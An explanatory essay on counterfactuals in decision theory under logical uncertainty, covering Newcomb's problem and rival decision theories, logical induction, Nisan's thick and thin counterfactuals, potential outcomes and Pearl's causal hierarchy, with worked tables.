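# Thick and thin counterfactuals for agents uncertain about logic

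## What is a counterfactual, and what is uncertainty about logic?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if something else were true, such as "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train." The supposition is usually false, but it need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now. This is a reason to think that he did swallow it.

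Philosophers use counterfactuals in accounts of causation, knowledge and free will. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses them more narrowly, to work out what would happen if an agent did each of the acts it is weighing. The agent will do only one of them, so most of the answers concern things that never happen. Even a perfect probability distribution usually leaves more than one answer open. Any rule for answering that fits the distribution is a thin counterfactual, and a notion that also ranks one of these rules as more natural or better than the others is a thick counterfactual. Counterfactuals are harder to define when the agent is uncertain about logic as well as about the world, because the supposition "I do the other thing" may then contradict a mathematical fact.

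### Three readings of "if"

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a rational agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. Suppose she takes the $100, and an onlooker asks how well she does if she takes the $1. The answer depends on what "if" means.

In propositional logic, "if A then B" is a material implication, which is false only when A is true and B is false. Since she did not take the $1, "if she took the $1, she is a millionaire" and "if she took the $1, she is penniless" are both true. An agent therefore can't use material implications to compare acts.

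The conditional probability of B given A is how likely B is among the cases where A holds. For example, a sensible person who picks up $1 and leaves $100 behind probably has a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a strange man nearby might be buying $1 bills for $1,000. An onlooker who learns that she took the $1 should therefore guess that she did rather well.

On the counterfactual reading she would simply have been $99 poorer. Reaching for the smaller bill does not make a buyer appear.

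Some invented numbers show where the last two readings part. Let the onlooker's probabilities, before she chooses, be these:

| | Buyer nearby | No buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the $1 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| She takes the $100 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Total | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The four inner cells form a joint distribution, an assignment of probabilities to every combination of values of the two variables. To condition on her taking the $1, the onlooker keeps only the top row and rescales it to sum to one. The probability of a buyer is then 0.009/0.010, or 90 per cent. In general, P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A), which is defined only when P(A) is not zero. Two variables are independent when conditioning on one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, or equivalently when every cell equals its row total times its column total. For the top left cell, that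 product is 0.0001. The actual entry is ninety times larger, so her choice is strong evidence about the buyer.

Now the onlooker sees her take the $100. The probability of a buyer drops to 0.001/0.990, about one in a thousand. If she had taken the $1 instead, with the street just as it was, she would almost certainly have ended up with one dollar. This calculation holds the buyer fixed because we know from background knowledge that buyers draw people to dollar bills, and not the other way round. Someone who believed that picking up dollar bills summons buyers could accept the same four numbers, so the numbers alone don't justify holding the buyer fixed.

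### Four ways to weigh an act

The main decision theories share a formula. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that *o* obtains in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, locate the disagreement in the hooked arrow, which is to say in the meaning of "if".

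Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the usual example of a case where the theories disagree. An agent faces a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take B alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take B alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

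| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** reads the arrow as conditional probability, so the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. She considers what she would expect to find in the box if she learned that she had taken only B. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking only B, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both boxes, so she takes only B.

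Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, the agent chooses the act whose causal or counterfactual consequences have the highest expected value. Her choice cannot change what is in box B, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. If *p* is her probability that B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so she takes both. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all of CDT's founders either stated it with counterfactuals or accepted a version that did. One common formal version adds a causal model to the probabilities, in the form of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sets the act to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged.

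**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent choose as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever that output matters. Here it determines her own act and also affects the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of her. She treats the act and the prediction much like the outputs of two working calculators, which must agree on 6288 + 1048 even on opposite sides of the globe. When she asks what would happen if her procedure returned "one box", she lets the prediction change with the answer. She therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

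EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories disagree in other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of standard EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this conclusion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. Under FDT, the agent has no reason to think the lesion would vary with her decision, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of her reasoning.

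Wei Dai proposed **updateless decision theory (UDT)** in 2009 (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and a UDT agent follows the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she sees nothing informative before choosing, so she only compares the policies "take one box" and "take both", given that the predictor anticipates her policy. She takes one box. UDT differs from EDT and CDT when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills B only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes. Under EDT and CDT, an agent who sees the million and updates on it takes both boxes. A UDT agent leaves the thousand, since agents with the other policy nearly always find B empty. FDT gives the same result in this case, and Yudkowsky and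 Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred formal version also chooses among policies.

Philosophers still dispute whether taking both boxes is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the standard defence is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A causal theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent can predictably take one box. Both camps accept the payoffs and the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy. They disagree about whether an agent who supposes that she acts differently should also suppose that the prediction was different, and adding more probabilities to the problem would not settle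 that.

### Counterfactuals in speech and in choice

Abram Demski distinguishes linguistic counterfactuals, which people use in ordinary speech, from decision-theoretic ones, which an agent uses to choose an act. He thinks a theory of how people use "would have" is not what the agent needs, or at least not directly.

Demski treats linguistic counterfactuals as conditional probabilities from a standpoint other than the speaker's present beliefs. Someone who says "if it had rained, we would not have come" knows that they came, so she gets the sentence by conditioning her beliefs from that morning on rain, not her present ones. Where going back in time does not work, Demski uses the standpoint of a reasonable third party who lacks the details. The test of such an account is whether it matches what speakers mean. Speakers accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but can still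 reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", so they mean something quite specific by a counterfactual.

Decision-theoretic counterfactuals are judged differently, by whether an agent that relies on them chooses well. Planning often uses ordinary conditionals, as when an engineer builds a bridge so that it will stand if a heavy lorry crosses it, so one might doubt that it needs counterfactuals at all. Demski grants that all sorts of conditionals can enter into the reasoning behind a decision. His claim concerns the values that the decision procedure finally compares, one for each act. If those values behave like conditional expectations, the agent is following EDT and doesn't need counterfactuals. The values are counterfactual if they stay well defined even for acts that the agent knows it will not do.

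This gives a fairly sharp criterion. It also raises the question of how an agent could learn, before acting, what it will not do. One way is to work out the result of its own calculation.

### Uncertainty about an unfinished calculation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output may be uncertain because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw. It may also be uncertain because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and nobody has done the calculation. One has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but can work out the digit by thinking alone, because the definition of π already determines it. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

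Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logic. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the implied claim to be at least as probable. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies that it is a 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without calculating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues relax this by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price each day is the sentence's probability that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover releases proofs. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices against which no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders can profit without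 understanding the mathematics. For example, if shares in a sentence and its negation together cost well under a dollar, a trader can buy both and profit whichever is true. Such trades push the prices towards consistency.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. It explains that the construction values holdings across all the assignments of true and false that propositional logic has not yet excluded, so sentences that no proof will ever settle can keep a price above zero. A market that paid out only on proof would price provability rather than truth.

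Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences, with proven guarantees. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and they reflect patterns well before the theorem prover confirms them. For "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", they settle near 10 per cent when *n* is large, provided no efficient method predicts the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow to use and that its guarantees hold only in the long run.

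The prices do not provide a causal model. They are in effect a much larger version of the table for the two bills, with sentences in place of buyers, and they can show that two sentences are correlated but not which depends on which. An agent that follows CDT needs a graph of causes as well as probabilities. One that follows FDT needs a graph that also covers logical dependence, a graph Yudkowsky and Soares take as given.

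The guarantees also do not cover suppositions that are logically false. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the answer would have been about certain elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, classical logic permits any answer, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor probably gives sensible answers to such a question before the theorem is proved, but they cannot prove this. In the limit, the probability that the theorem is false goes to zero, and conditioning on its being false is no longer reliable. They list this as an open problem and note that it matters for decision-making.

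### Why the act not taken contradicts logic

Suppose the choice is made not by the woman but by a program that reads the values of the two bills and returns the larger. On the inputs 1 and 100 it returns 100, and this is as necessary as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7336. "The coin landed tails" could have been true even if it is false, but "This program, on these inputs, returns 1" could not have been true. The output of any deterministic agent, however complex, is necessary in the same way once its code and inputs are fixed. Asking what would happen if the program took the other bill therefore poses a logical counterfactual, one whose supposition contradicts a logical or mathematical fact. Logical counterfactuals belong to a wider class that philosophers call counterpossibles.

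The agent could instead suppose that it ran a different program, which involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this and find that it does not help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor modelled the program the agent actually runs. For the prediction to match the imagined act, the agent must also imagine every predictor of its actual program behaving as if that program had returned something else, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

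The other readings of "if" do not help an agent that has worked out its own output. Under material implication, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a false statement implies everything, so if the agent won't take the $1, taking it implies both riches and ruin. Under conditional probability, that act has probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0. An agent that has not finished the calculation still gives both outputs some probability, so it can condition on either. But its answer may be wrong in the same way as the onlooker's, because learning that it was about to return 1 would give it reason to suspect that the $1 bill was somehow the better one.

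## Why does a probability distribution not settle what would have happened?

With the two bills, the conditional probabilities were misleading because the woman's choice was strong evidence about the buyer. The same difficulty can arise even when the choice is evidence of nothing. Nisan's *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (2018), the short post that introduced the two terms, has an example in which a guess and a coin are independent.

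### The coin and the guess

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and covers it. You guess heads, but it shows tails. What would it have shown if you had guessed tails? The obvious answer is tails, because the coin had already landed.

In Nisan's original wording, the guess seems to come before the flip. A commenter objected that saying "heads" or "tails" might disturb the toss, so the answer would depend on how precisely people can flip coins. Nisan agreed that he should have put the guess after the flip and before anyone looks at the coin.

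If you are equally likely to guess heads or tails, each of the four combinations of your guess (A) and the coin (C) has probability 1/4. The variable X = A XOR C records whether the two differ. Like C, X takes each of its two values half the time and is independent of your guess, so a rule that holds X fixed fits this distribution as well as a rule that holds C fixed. But the rules disagree about what would have happened. You guessed heads and the coin showed tails. If you had guessed tails instead, the coin would still show tails with C held fixed, but it would show heads with X held fixed.

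| What the rule holds fixed | Coin, given that you guessed heads | Coin, had you guessed tails |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | tails | tails |
| "Guess differs from coin" | tails | heads |

Nisan is right to call the second answer "clearly silly", because we know that guesses don't turn coins over, but the four probabilities don't contain that knowledge. Objecting that X is an artificial variable built from the other two doesn't help, because C equals A XOR X. As another commenter noticed, one could just as well start from the guess and the difference and treat the coin as the artificial variable.

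This matters little for coins, since everybody knows enough about cause and effect to pick the right answer. Nisan's concern is logical uncertainty. If we replace the coin with the parity of a distant digit of π, a logical inductor that cannot yet compute the digit might assign the same four probabilities, and it supplies nothing else. We want to say that the digit would have been the same whatever the agent guessed, but the probabilities give us no reason to hold the digit fixed rather than the difference between its parity and the guess.

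### Permutations, and how many rules they allow

Nisan wanted a definition of thin counterfactuals broad enough to allow both answers, and he gave three of increasing generality. The narrowest applies to independent discrete variables A and C, where C is uniform (all its values are equally likely). A thin counterfactual then assigns to each value a of A a permutation φ(a), which is a rearrangement of the values of C, such as swapping heads and tails.

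When a reader asked what the permutations were for, Nisan replied with the rule that uses them. If you observe A = a and C = c, then had A been a′, C would have been

c′ = φ(a′)(φ(a)⁻¹(c)).

The inner part undoes the permutation for the guess you made, which recovers a hidden label. The outer part applies the permutation for the guess you are imagining to that same label. To get the silly answer, let φ(tails) change nothing and let φ(heads) swap heads and tails. You guessed heads and saw tails, so undoing the swap gives the label "heads". φ(tails) leaves that label unchanged, so the coin would have shown heads if you had guessed tails. If both permutations change nothing, the same calculation gives tails.

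With *m* possible guesses and *n* equally likely outcomes, there are (*n*!)^*m* ways to choose the permutations. Rearranging the hidden labels in the same way for every guess cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't change the answers. There are *n*! such rearrangements, which leaves (*n*!)^(*m*−1) distinct rules. That gives the 2 rules in the table for the coin, and 36 rules for three guesses and three outcomes. Six guesses at the roll of a fair die give about 190 trillion rules, and only one of them always leaves the die as it fell.

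*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reaches the same formula from machine learning. It considers a model that generates outcomes by drawing random noise and passing it through a function, with one function per action. To find what another action would have done, the user inverts the actual action's function to recover the noise, then passes that noise through the alternative action's function, as in Nisan's rule. The paper proves that relabelling the noise separately for each action can change the counterfactuals without changing any prediction about actual outcomes. More data or a better model does not settle the counterfactuals, since even a perfect model of every action's outcomes allows this relabelling.

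### Biased coins and hidden noise

The permutation definition covers only uniform outcomes. Nisan's next definition starts from any joint distribution over A and a second variable Y. It defines a thin counterfactual as a random variable Z, independent of A, together with a one-to-one matching of A × Z with A × Y that preserves probabilities and leaves the value of A unchanged. For discrete variables, this means that given any value of A, each value of Z corresponds to exactly one value of Y with the same probability. This correspondence can differ between values of A.

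Requiring Z to be independent of the act rules out some counterfactuals. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, your guess differs from the coin 10 per cent of the time when you guess heads and 90 per cent of the time when you guess tails. "Guess differs from coin" now depends on the guess, so it can't serve as Z. Only the rule that holds the coin fixed remains, because an outcome with probability 0.9 can only correspond to another with probability 0.9. The same happens whenever the outcome is independent of the act and no two outcomes are equally likely.

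Unfortunately, the definition can also exclude every thin counterfactual, as it does in the two-bill example. The probability of a buyer there was 90 per cent given that she took the $1 and about 0.1 per cent given that she took the $100, and no single Z can match both pairs of probabilities one to one.

The most general definition uses probability kernels. A kernel is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over outputs to each input, such as a table of the coin's chances for each guess. Given a probability space A and a kernel κ from A to Y, a thin counterfactual is a probability space Z and a kernel λ from A × Z to Y such that

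∫_Z λ dz = κ.

Here Z is hidden noise, and λ gives the chances of each outcome once both the act and the noise are known. The equation requires that averaging over the noise returns the original chances. Nothing now requires the outcome to reveal the noise completely, and this lets the rival answers back in for the 90 per cent coin. One example has three hidden states:

| Probability of the state | Coin if you guess heads | Coin if you guess tails |
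|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | heads | heads |
| 0.1 | tails | heads |
| 0.1 | heads | tails |

Whichever guess you make, the coin shows heads 90 per cent of the time. But if you guess heads and see tails, you must be in the middle row, where the coin would have shown heads had you guessed tails. You can also mix this rule with the sensible one by moving equal amounts of probability from the last two rows and dividing the total equally between the first row and a new row with tails in both columns. The coin still shows heads 90 per cent of the time under either guess. But if you guess heads and see tails, the probability that the coin would still have shown tails had you guessed tails can now be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much you moved.

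The bias still limits the answers in the other direction. If you guessed heads and saw heads, every rule of this kind gives a probability of at least 8/9 that the coin would also have shown heads had you guessed tails, because tails is too rare for the rules to differ more than that.

In the comments, Nisan said he had just learned about probability kernels from another user and might be using them wrong. The equation makes sense, because averaging λ over the noise gives a kernel from A to Y, but some odd choices of Z and λ also satisfy it. Suppose Z has only one value, so that λ is just κ and there is no hidden noise to hold fixed. You guessed heads and saw the fair coin land tails. If you now ask what the coin would have shown had you guessed heads, the answer is 50 per cent for each side. This violates a principle that most theories of counterfactuals accept, that supposing something already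 true changes nothing. According to Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, philosophers call this principle centering and scientists call it consistency. Requiring λ to return a single definite outcome for each act and noise value would restore it.

A more serious limitation is that all three definitions make Z, the thing held fixed, independent of the act, and the buyer in the two-bill example is not independent of it. If κ is the conditional probabilities from that table, every thin counterfactual gives roughly a 90 per cent chance that a buyer would have been there had she taken the $1. None gives the sensible answer, that the street would have been as it was. One could avoid this by choosing a different κ, made up of the chances of a buyer if somebody forced her to take one bill or the other. But anyone who can supply those chances already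 has some causal knowledge. In effect, the definitions assume an answer to the question of what her act influences, and they show how much remains open even then.

### When the choice of rule changes a decision

Suppose an agent wins 1 for a correct guess about the fair coin and 0 otherwise. Before the agent has any evidence, the ambiguity doesn't affect the expected utility of either guess. Each guess is right with probability 0.5, whether the agent holds the coin fixed or holds "guess differs from coin" fixed. This is true in general because the kernel equation requires every thin counterfactual to average out to the same chances for a given act. An agent that has learned nothing about the noise therefore assigns a given act the same expected utility under every thin counterfactual.

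Now let the agent learn that the coin shows tails, while it is 99 per cent sure that it is going to guess heads. The values come apart:

| What the agent holds fixed | Value of guessing heads | Value of guessing tails |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0 | 1 |
| "Guess differs from coin" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the first row, the agent should switch to tails. On the second, it is 99 per cent sure that its guess and the coin differ, and it assumes this would hold whichever guess it made. Both guesses therefore look equally good to it, whatever probability it puts on guessing heads. An agent that expects to answer wrongly then sees no reason to change its answer, even though it knows which answer is right.

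Conditional probability gives sensible values here as long as the agent assigns some probability to guessing tails. Given that the coin shows tails and the agent guesses tails, the agent is right with probability 1. But if the agent becomes certain that it will guess heads, the conditional probability is 0/0, and only a counterfactual can give a value to guessing tails.

The same difference matters when looking back at a decision. *Counterfactual World Models* describes a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Beforehand, a planner can only average over the possible currents. Afterwards, the boat's position is evidence about the actual current, and one can ask where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current. The paper's method takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that an ordinary predictive model expects between the two headings. In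 simulated tasks, it found an action that would have reached the goal in 35 to 69 per cent of events. A planner that knew the simulator perfectly but did not see the outcome did so in 14 to 23 per cent.

These gains depend on the physical assumption that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. Without some such assumption, the method can do worse than using no method at all. Suppose the outcome is a random number *U* between 0 and 1 under one action and 1 − *U* under the other. Reusing the observed outcome gives four times the expected squared error of ignoring it. Nobody could detect the problem from records of actual outcomes, because *U* and 1 − *U* have the same distribution.

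### Potential outcomes in medicine

Statisticians met this problem long before Nisan's post. In the potential-outcomes framework, also called the Rubin causal model, each patient has an outcome with a treatment and an outcome without it. Lin pictures these as two face-down cards. One has "if Take = 1" on its back, the other has "if Take = 0", and the face of each shows whether the patient would be cured. The patient turns over only the card whose condition comes true. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes the framework as a finite population with a probability for each individual and a function from individuals to outcomes, so the choice of individual plays the role of Nisan's Z.

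A randomised trial in effect turns over a random sample of each type of card. It can estimate the share of cures on each type, and the difference between these shares is the average effect of the treatment. But it does not show how the cards pair up. Suppose half the patients recover in each arm of a trial. Every patient's two cards might match, in which case the drug does nothing. The same results would appear if every patient's cards differed, with the drug curing half the patients and preventing the rest from recovering. As *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out, nobody can rerun the experiment on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug.

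Researchers can sometimes learn more by adding an assumption. Lin describes trials in which people learn whether they are in the treatment group but decide for themselves whether to take the treatment. Compliers take it only if assigned to it, and defiers only if not. Suppose 70 per cent of those assigned to the treatment take it, as do 20 per cent of the others. This is compatible with anything from 50 per cent compliers and no defiers to 70 per cent compliers and 20 per cent defiers. If researchers assume there are no defiers, the share of compliers is exactly 50 per cent, and they can estimate the treatment's average effect on compliers. The economist Joshua Angrist used this method to study military service and later earnings, with the Vietnam draft lottery as the assignment. A defier would have been someone who volunteered if not drafted but avoided service if drafted. It is reasonable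 to think there were none, but the frequencies alone would not support that judgement without some knowledge of people and wars.

Some statisticians doubt whether the pairing of the cards means anything. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) follows Philip Dawid in calling claims about it untestable in principle, since nobody can observe the noise under two interventions at once. The cards also depend on conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the patient would be cured if treated or she would not be cured if treated. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this principle. If treatment would have given a patient a 60 per cent chance of a cure, then she might have been cured and might not have been. On his view, it is false that she would have been cured and also false that she would not have been. Nisan's kernel definition is compatible with Lewis's view because λ may leave the outcome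 to chance even when the noise is known.

*On Joint Distributions, Counterfactual Values, and Hidden Variables in Relation to Contextuality* (2018) proposes a way to avoid the metaphysics: a claim about what another measurement would have shown just means that one can construct a certain joint distribution over variables that nobody observes together. Such a distribution is called a coupling, and whether one with given properties exists is a mathematical question with a definite answer. This defends thin counterfactuals well. For the fair coin, though, both rules correspond to valid couplings, and an agent deciding whether to switch its guess needs to know which one to use.

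### Two environments that one agent cannot tell apart

Armstrong (2018) brings the problem closer to decision-making in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent acting in an environment it can only partly observe. In Armstrong's example, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action has its own two equally likely outcomes, labeled 0 and 1 here.

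Two environments can give each action the same outcome probabilities but differ on what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose there are two actions, each with outcome 0 or 1. In the first environment, chance picks the outcome separately for each action, with equal probability. In the second, one of two equally likely hidden starting states gives 0 for both actions, and the other gives 1 for both. In either environment, an agent sees 0 half the time whichever action it takes, so it can never work out which environment it is in. Armstrong calls such environments equivalent. But if the agent takes one action and sees 0, the other action would have given 0 or 1 with equal probability in the first environment, and would certainly have given 0 in the second.

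Armstrong defines a stricter relation, counterfactual equivalence, by imagining several agents for whom every chance event turns out the same way. If one agent takes the first action and sees 0 while another takes the second and sees 1, they cannot be in the environment with two hidden states. He then proves that every such environment is counterfactually equivalent, for any finite number of turns, to a deterministic one whose uncertainty lies entirely in its starting state, which is much like the Z in Nisan's definitions. However, the proof relies on Armstrong's convention that the chances attached to different actions are independent unless the model links them through a state. His formalism therefore already picks a coupling, which the frequencies alone do not determine.

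The shared environment suggests how people come to know the right answer about coins. Two people can make opposite guesses about the same covered coin and then look at it together. One of them always turns out to be right, which would be strange if guessing caused the coin to show the opposite face. To apply this to your own guess, you need only assume that it affects the coin no differently from anyone else's. A deterministic program has no comparable way to test what would follow from its other output, because two copies of it with the same inputs always return the same answer.

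### The causal hierarchy theorem

The 90 per cent coin suggests that the ambiguity does not depend on the symmetrical numbers in the other examples. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a much more general result for structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed and whose counterfactuals Nisan counts as thick. Such a model has a probability distribution over background variables and, for each remaining variable, a function that determines its value from the background and from other variables.

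One can use a model of this kind to answer three sorts of question: what to expect after observing something, what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. One of their examples shows how much the answers can differ. Let *X* be 1 if a patient takes a treatment and *Y* be 1 if the patient survives, and let U₁ and U₂ be two fair coin flips in the background. In all three models below, the four combinations of *X* and *Y* occur equally often.

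| Model | Survival if everyone takes the treatment | A patient took it and died. Would she have survived without it? |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = U₁, *Y* = U₂ | 50% | No |
| *X* = U₁, *Y* = U₂ if treated and 1 − U₂ if not | 50% | Yes |
| *X* = 1 when U₁ = U₂, *Y* = U₁, except that *Y* = 1 when *X* = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 | 75% | No |

The first two models repeat the example of Nisan's coin, with the treatment as the guess and survival as the coin. They predict the same results for every observation and every possible experiment, but they imply opposite answers about what would have happened to the dead patient. The last model matches them only on observations. In that model, the treatment would save a quarter of the patients, but none of that quarter takes it, so observers see no correlation while a trial would find a benefit. The treatment can therefore still have an effect even when treatment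 and survival are perfectly independent in the joint distribution.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, observations do not determine the answers about interventions, and interventions do not determine the counterfactuals. "Almost all" means that when models are grouped by their counterfactual answers and represented as points in a finite-dimensional space, the exceptions have zero volume. To show that interventions do not determine counterfactuals, they take two background states that give different values for some potential outcome and swap those values with a small probability. This changes how the potential outcomes pair up but leaves every experimental result unchanged.

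There are exceptions, such as when *Y* simply copies *X*. In that case, any model that matches the results of all experiments must also match every counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not rule out causal inference, because a researcher who can add assumptions about the mechanisms can often recover the missing answers.

The theorem assumes there is a true model, with its variables ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. A patient either would or would not have survived, but the data are not enough to tell which. For an agent that bets on a digit of π, nobody has specified the corresponding model. To do so, someone would first have to decide which mathematical facts depend on which, for instance whether "guess differs from digit" depends on the digit or the digit depends on it.

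## What makes one counterfactual more natural than another?

When several thin counterfactuals fit the same probabilities, someone has to choose between them. In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, Nisan writes of one being "more natural or better" than the others but does not explain what makes a counterfactual better, or for whom.

### Thick concepts in ethics

The established use of "thick" and "thin" in ethics comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Courage, treachery and brutality are thick concepts. Someone who calls an act treacherous condemns it and also describes it, since a treacherous act must betray a trust. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin concepts. Calling an act right evaluates it but gives almost no information about what kind of act it was.

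Nisan's terms only partly fit this usage. A thick counterfactual combines description with evaluation, because it must fit the probabilities and be better than its rivals. But a thin counterfactual involves no evaluation, whereas a thin concept in ethics is nearly all evaluation. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, also doubt that one can split a thick ethical concept into a neutral description and an attitude. They think an outsider who didn't share the attitude couldn't predict which new acts people would call treacherous. Thick counterfactuals are easy to split, because Nisan's definitions list the candidates before anyone ranks them. The ranking also needn't involve ethics. Two people who want opposite things can share a causal model of the coin and agree that it would still have landed the same way.

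### Where preferences can come in

Nisan's post does not mention preferences, but a ranking from worse to better depends on them in at least a weak sense, because it needs some standard of goodness. That standard might be simplicity or success in prediction, and everyone might share it.

A much stronger claim is that the standard is the agent's own utility. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals could then be right to use different counterfactuals. Someone who lost money by guessing heads might spare herself regret by deciding that the coin would have landed heads if she had guessed tails, but that is wishful thinking. An agent might have a better reason to use this standard if relying on a certain rule earned it more in the long run.

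Preferences can also be about counterfactuals. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Many people would rather hold a fair lottery than simply give the kidney to either patient. One patient dies either way, but the loser of a lottery would have lived if the draw had gone the other way. Standard expected utility theory cannot represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the lottery's value is the average of the two outcomes' values, and an average cannot exceed both.

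Their other example is the Allais paradox, in which people choose between lotteries with a hundred equally likely tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1, and L3 to L4. No assignment of utilities to sums of money yields both preferences, because L1 differs from L2 exactly as L3 differs from L4. Bradley and Stefánsson explain these preferences by regret. Someone who chooses L1 and draws ticket 1 knows that she could have had £2,400 for certain. Someone who gets nothing from L3 can tell herself that L4 would probably have paid nothing too, since 66 of the 67 tickets that lose in L3 also lose in L4.

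This consolation assumes that the same ticket would have come up whichever lottery she chose. If each lottery had a separate draw, L4 would have paid her £2,400 with a probability of 34 per cent. An agent who cares about what might have been therefore needs to pair the outcomes of one lottery with those of the other, and neither the odds of each lottery nor the fact that she cares determines which pairing is right.

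Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that counterfactual outcomes can have value. They deny that rationality requires "ethical actualism", the assumption that only what actually happens matters. If they are right, an agent can have preferences about counterfactuals even where an entirely objective standard determines which counterfactuals are true.

### Mechanisms and similar worlds

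Pearl's standard is causal. One infers the background variables from what actually happened, sets the variable in question to a new value, and recomputes the variables downstream of it. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe this as an intervention that leaves all causal non-descendants of the variable unaffected. No arrow runs from the guess to the coin, so changing the guess leaves the coin as it fell. Pearl's notion is thick because it uses the arrows to choose this answer over the others that fit the probabilities.

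Dehghani and colleagues note that interventions don't cover all counterfactuals. For example, "if Jones had shown no symptoms, he would not have swallowed arsenic" reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. Intervening on the symptoms doesn't change whether Jones swallowed arsenic, so the sentence would be true only if he had not in fact swallowed any. Pearl's networks also leave open where the agent belongs. The forum post *Decision theory* describes at least three plausible ways to set up a network that defines what an agent "would" get. One of the three gives the "timeless" counterfactuals of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

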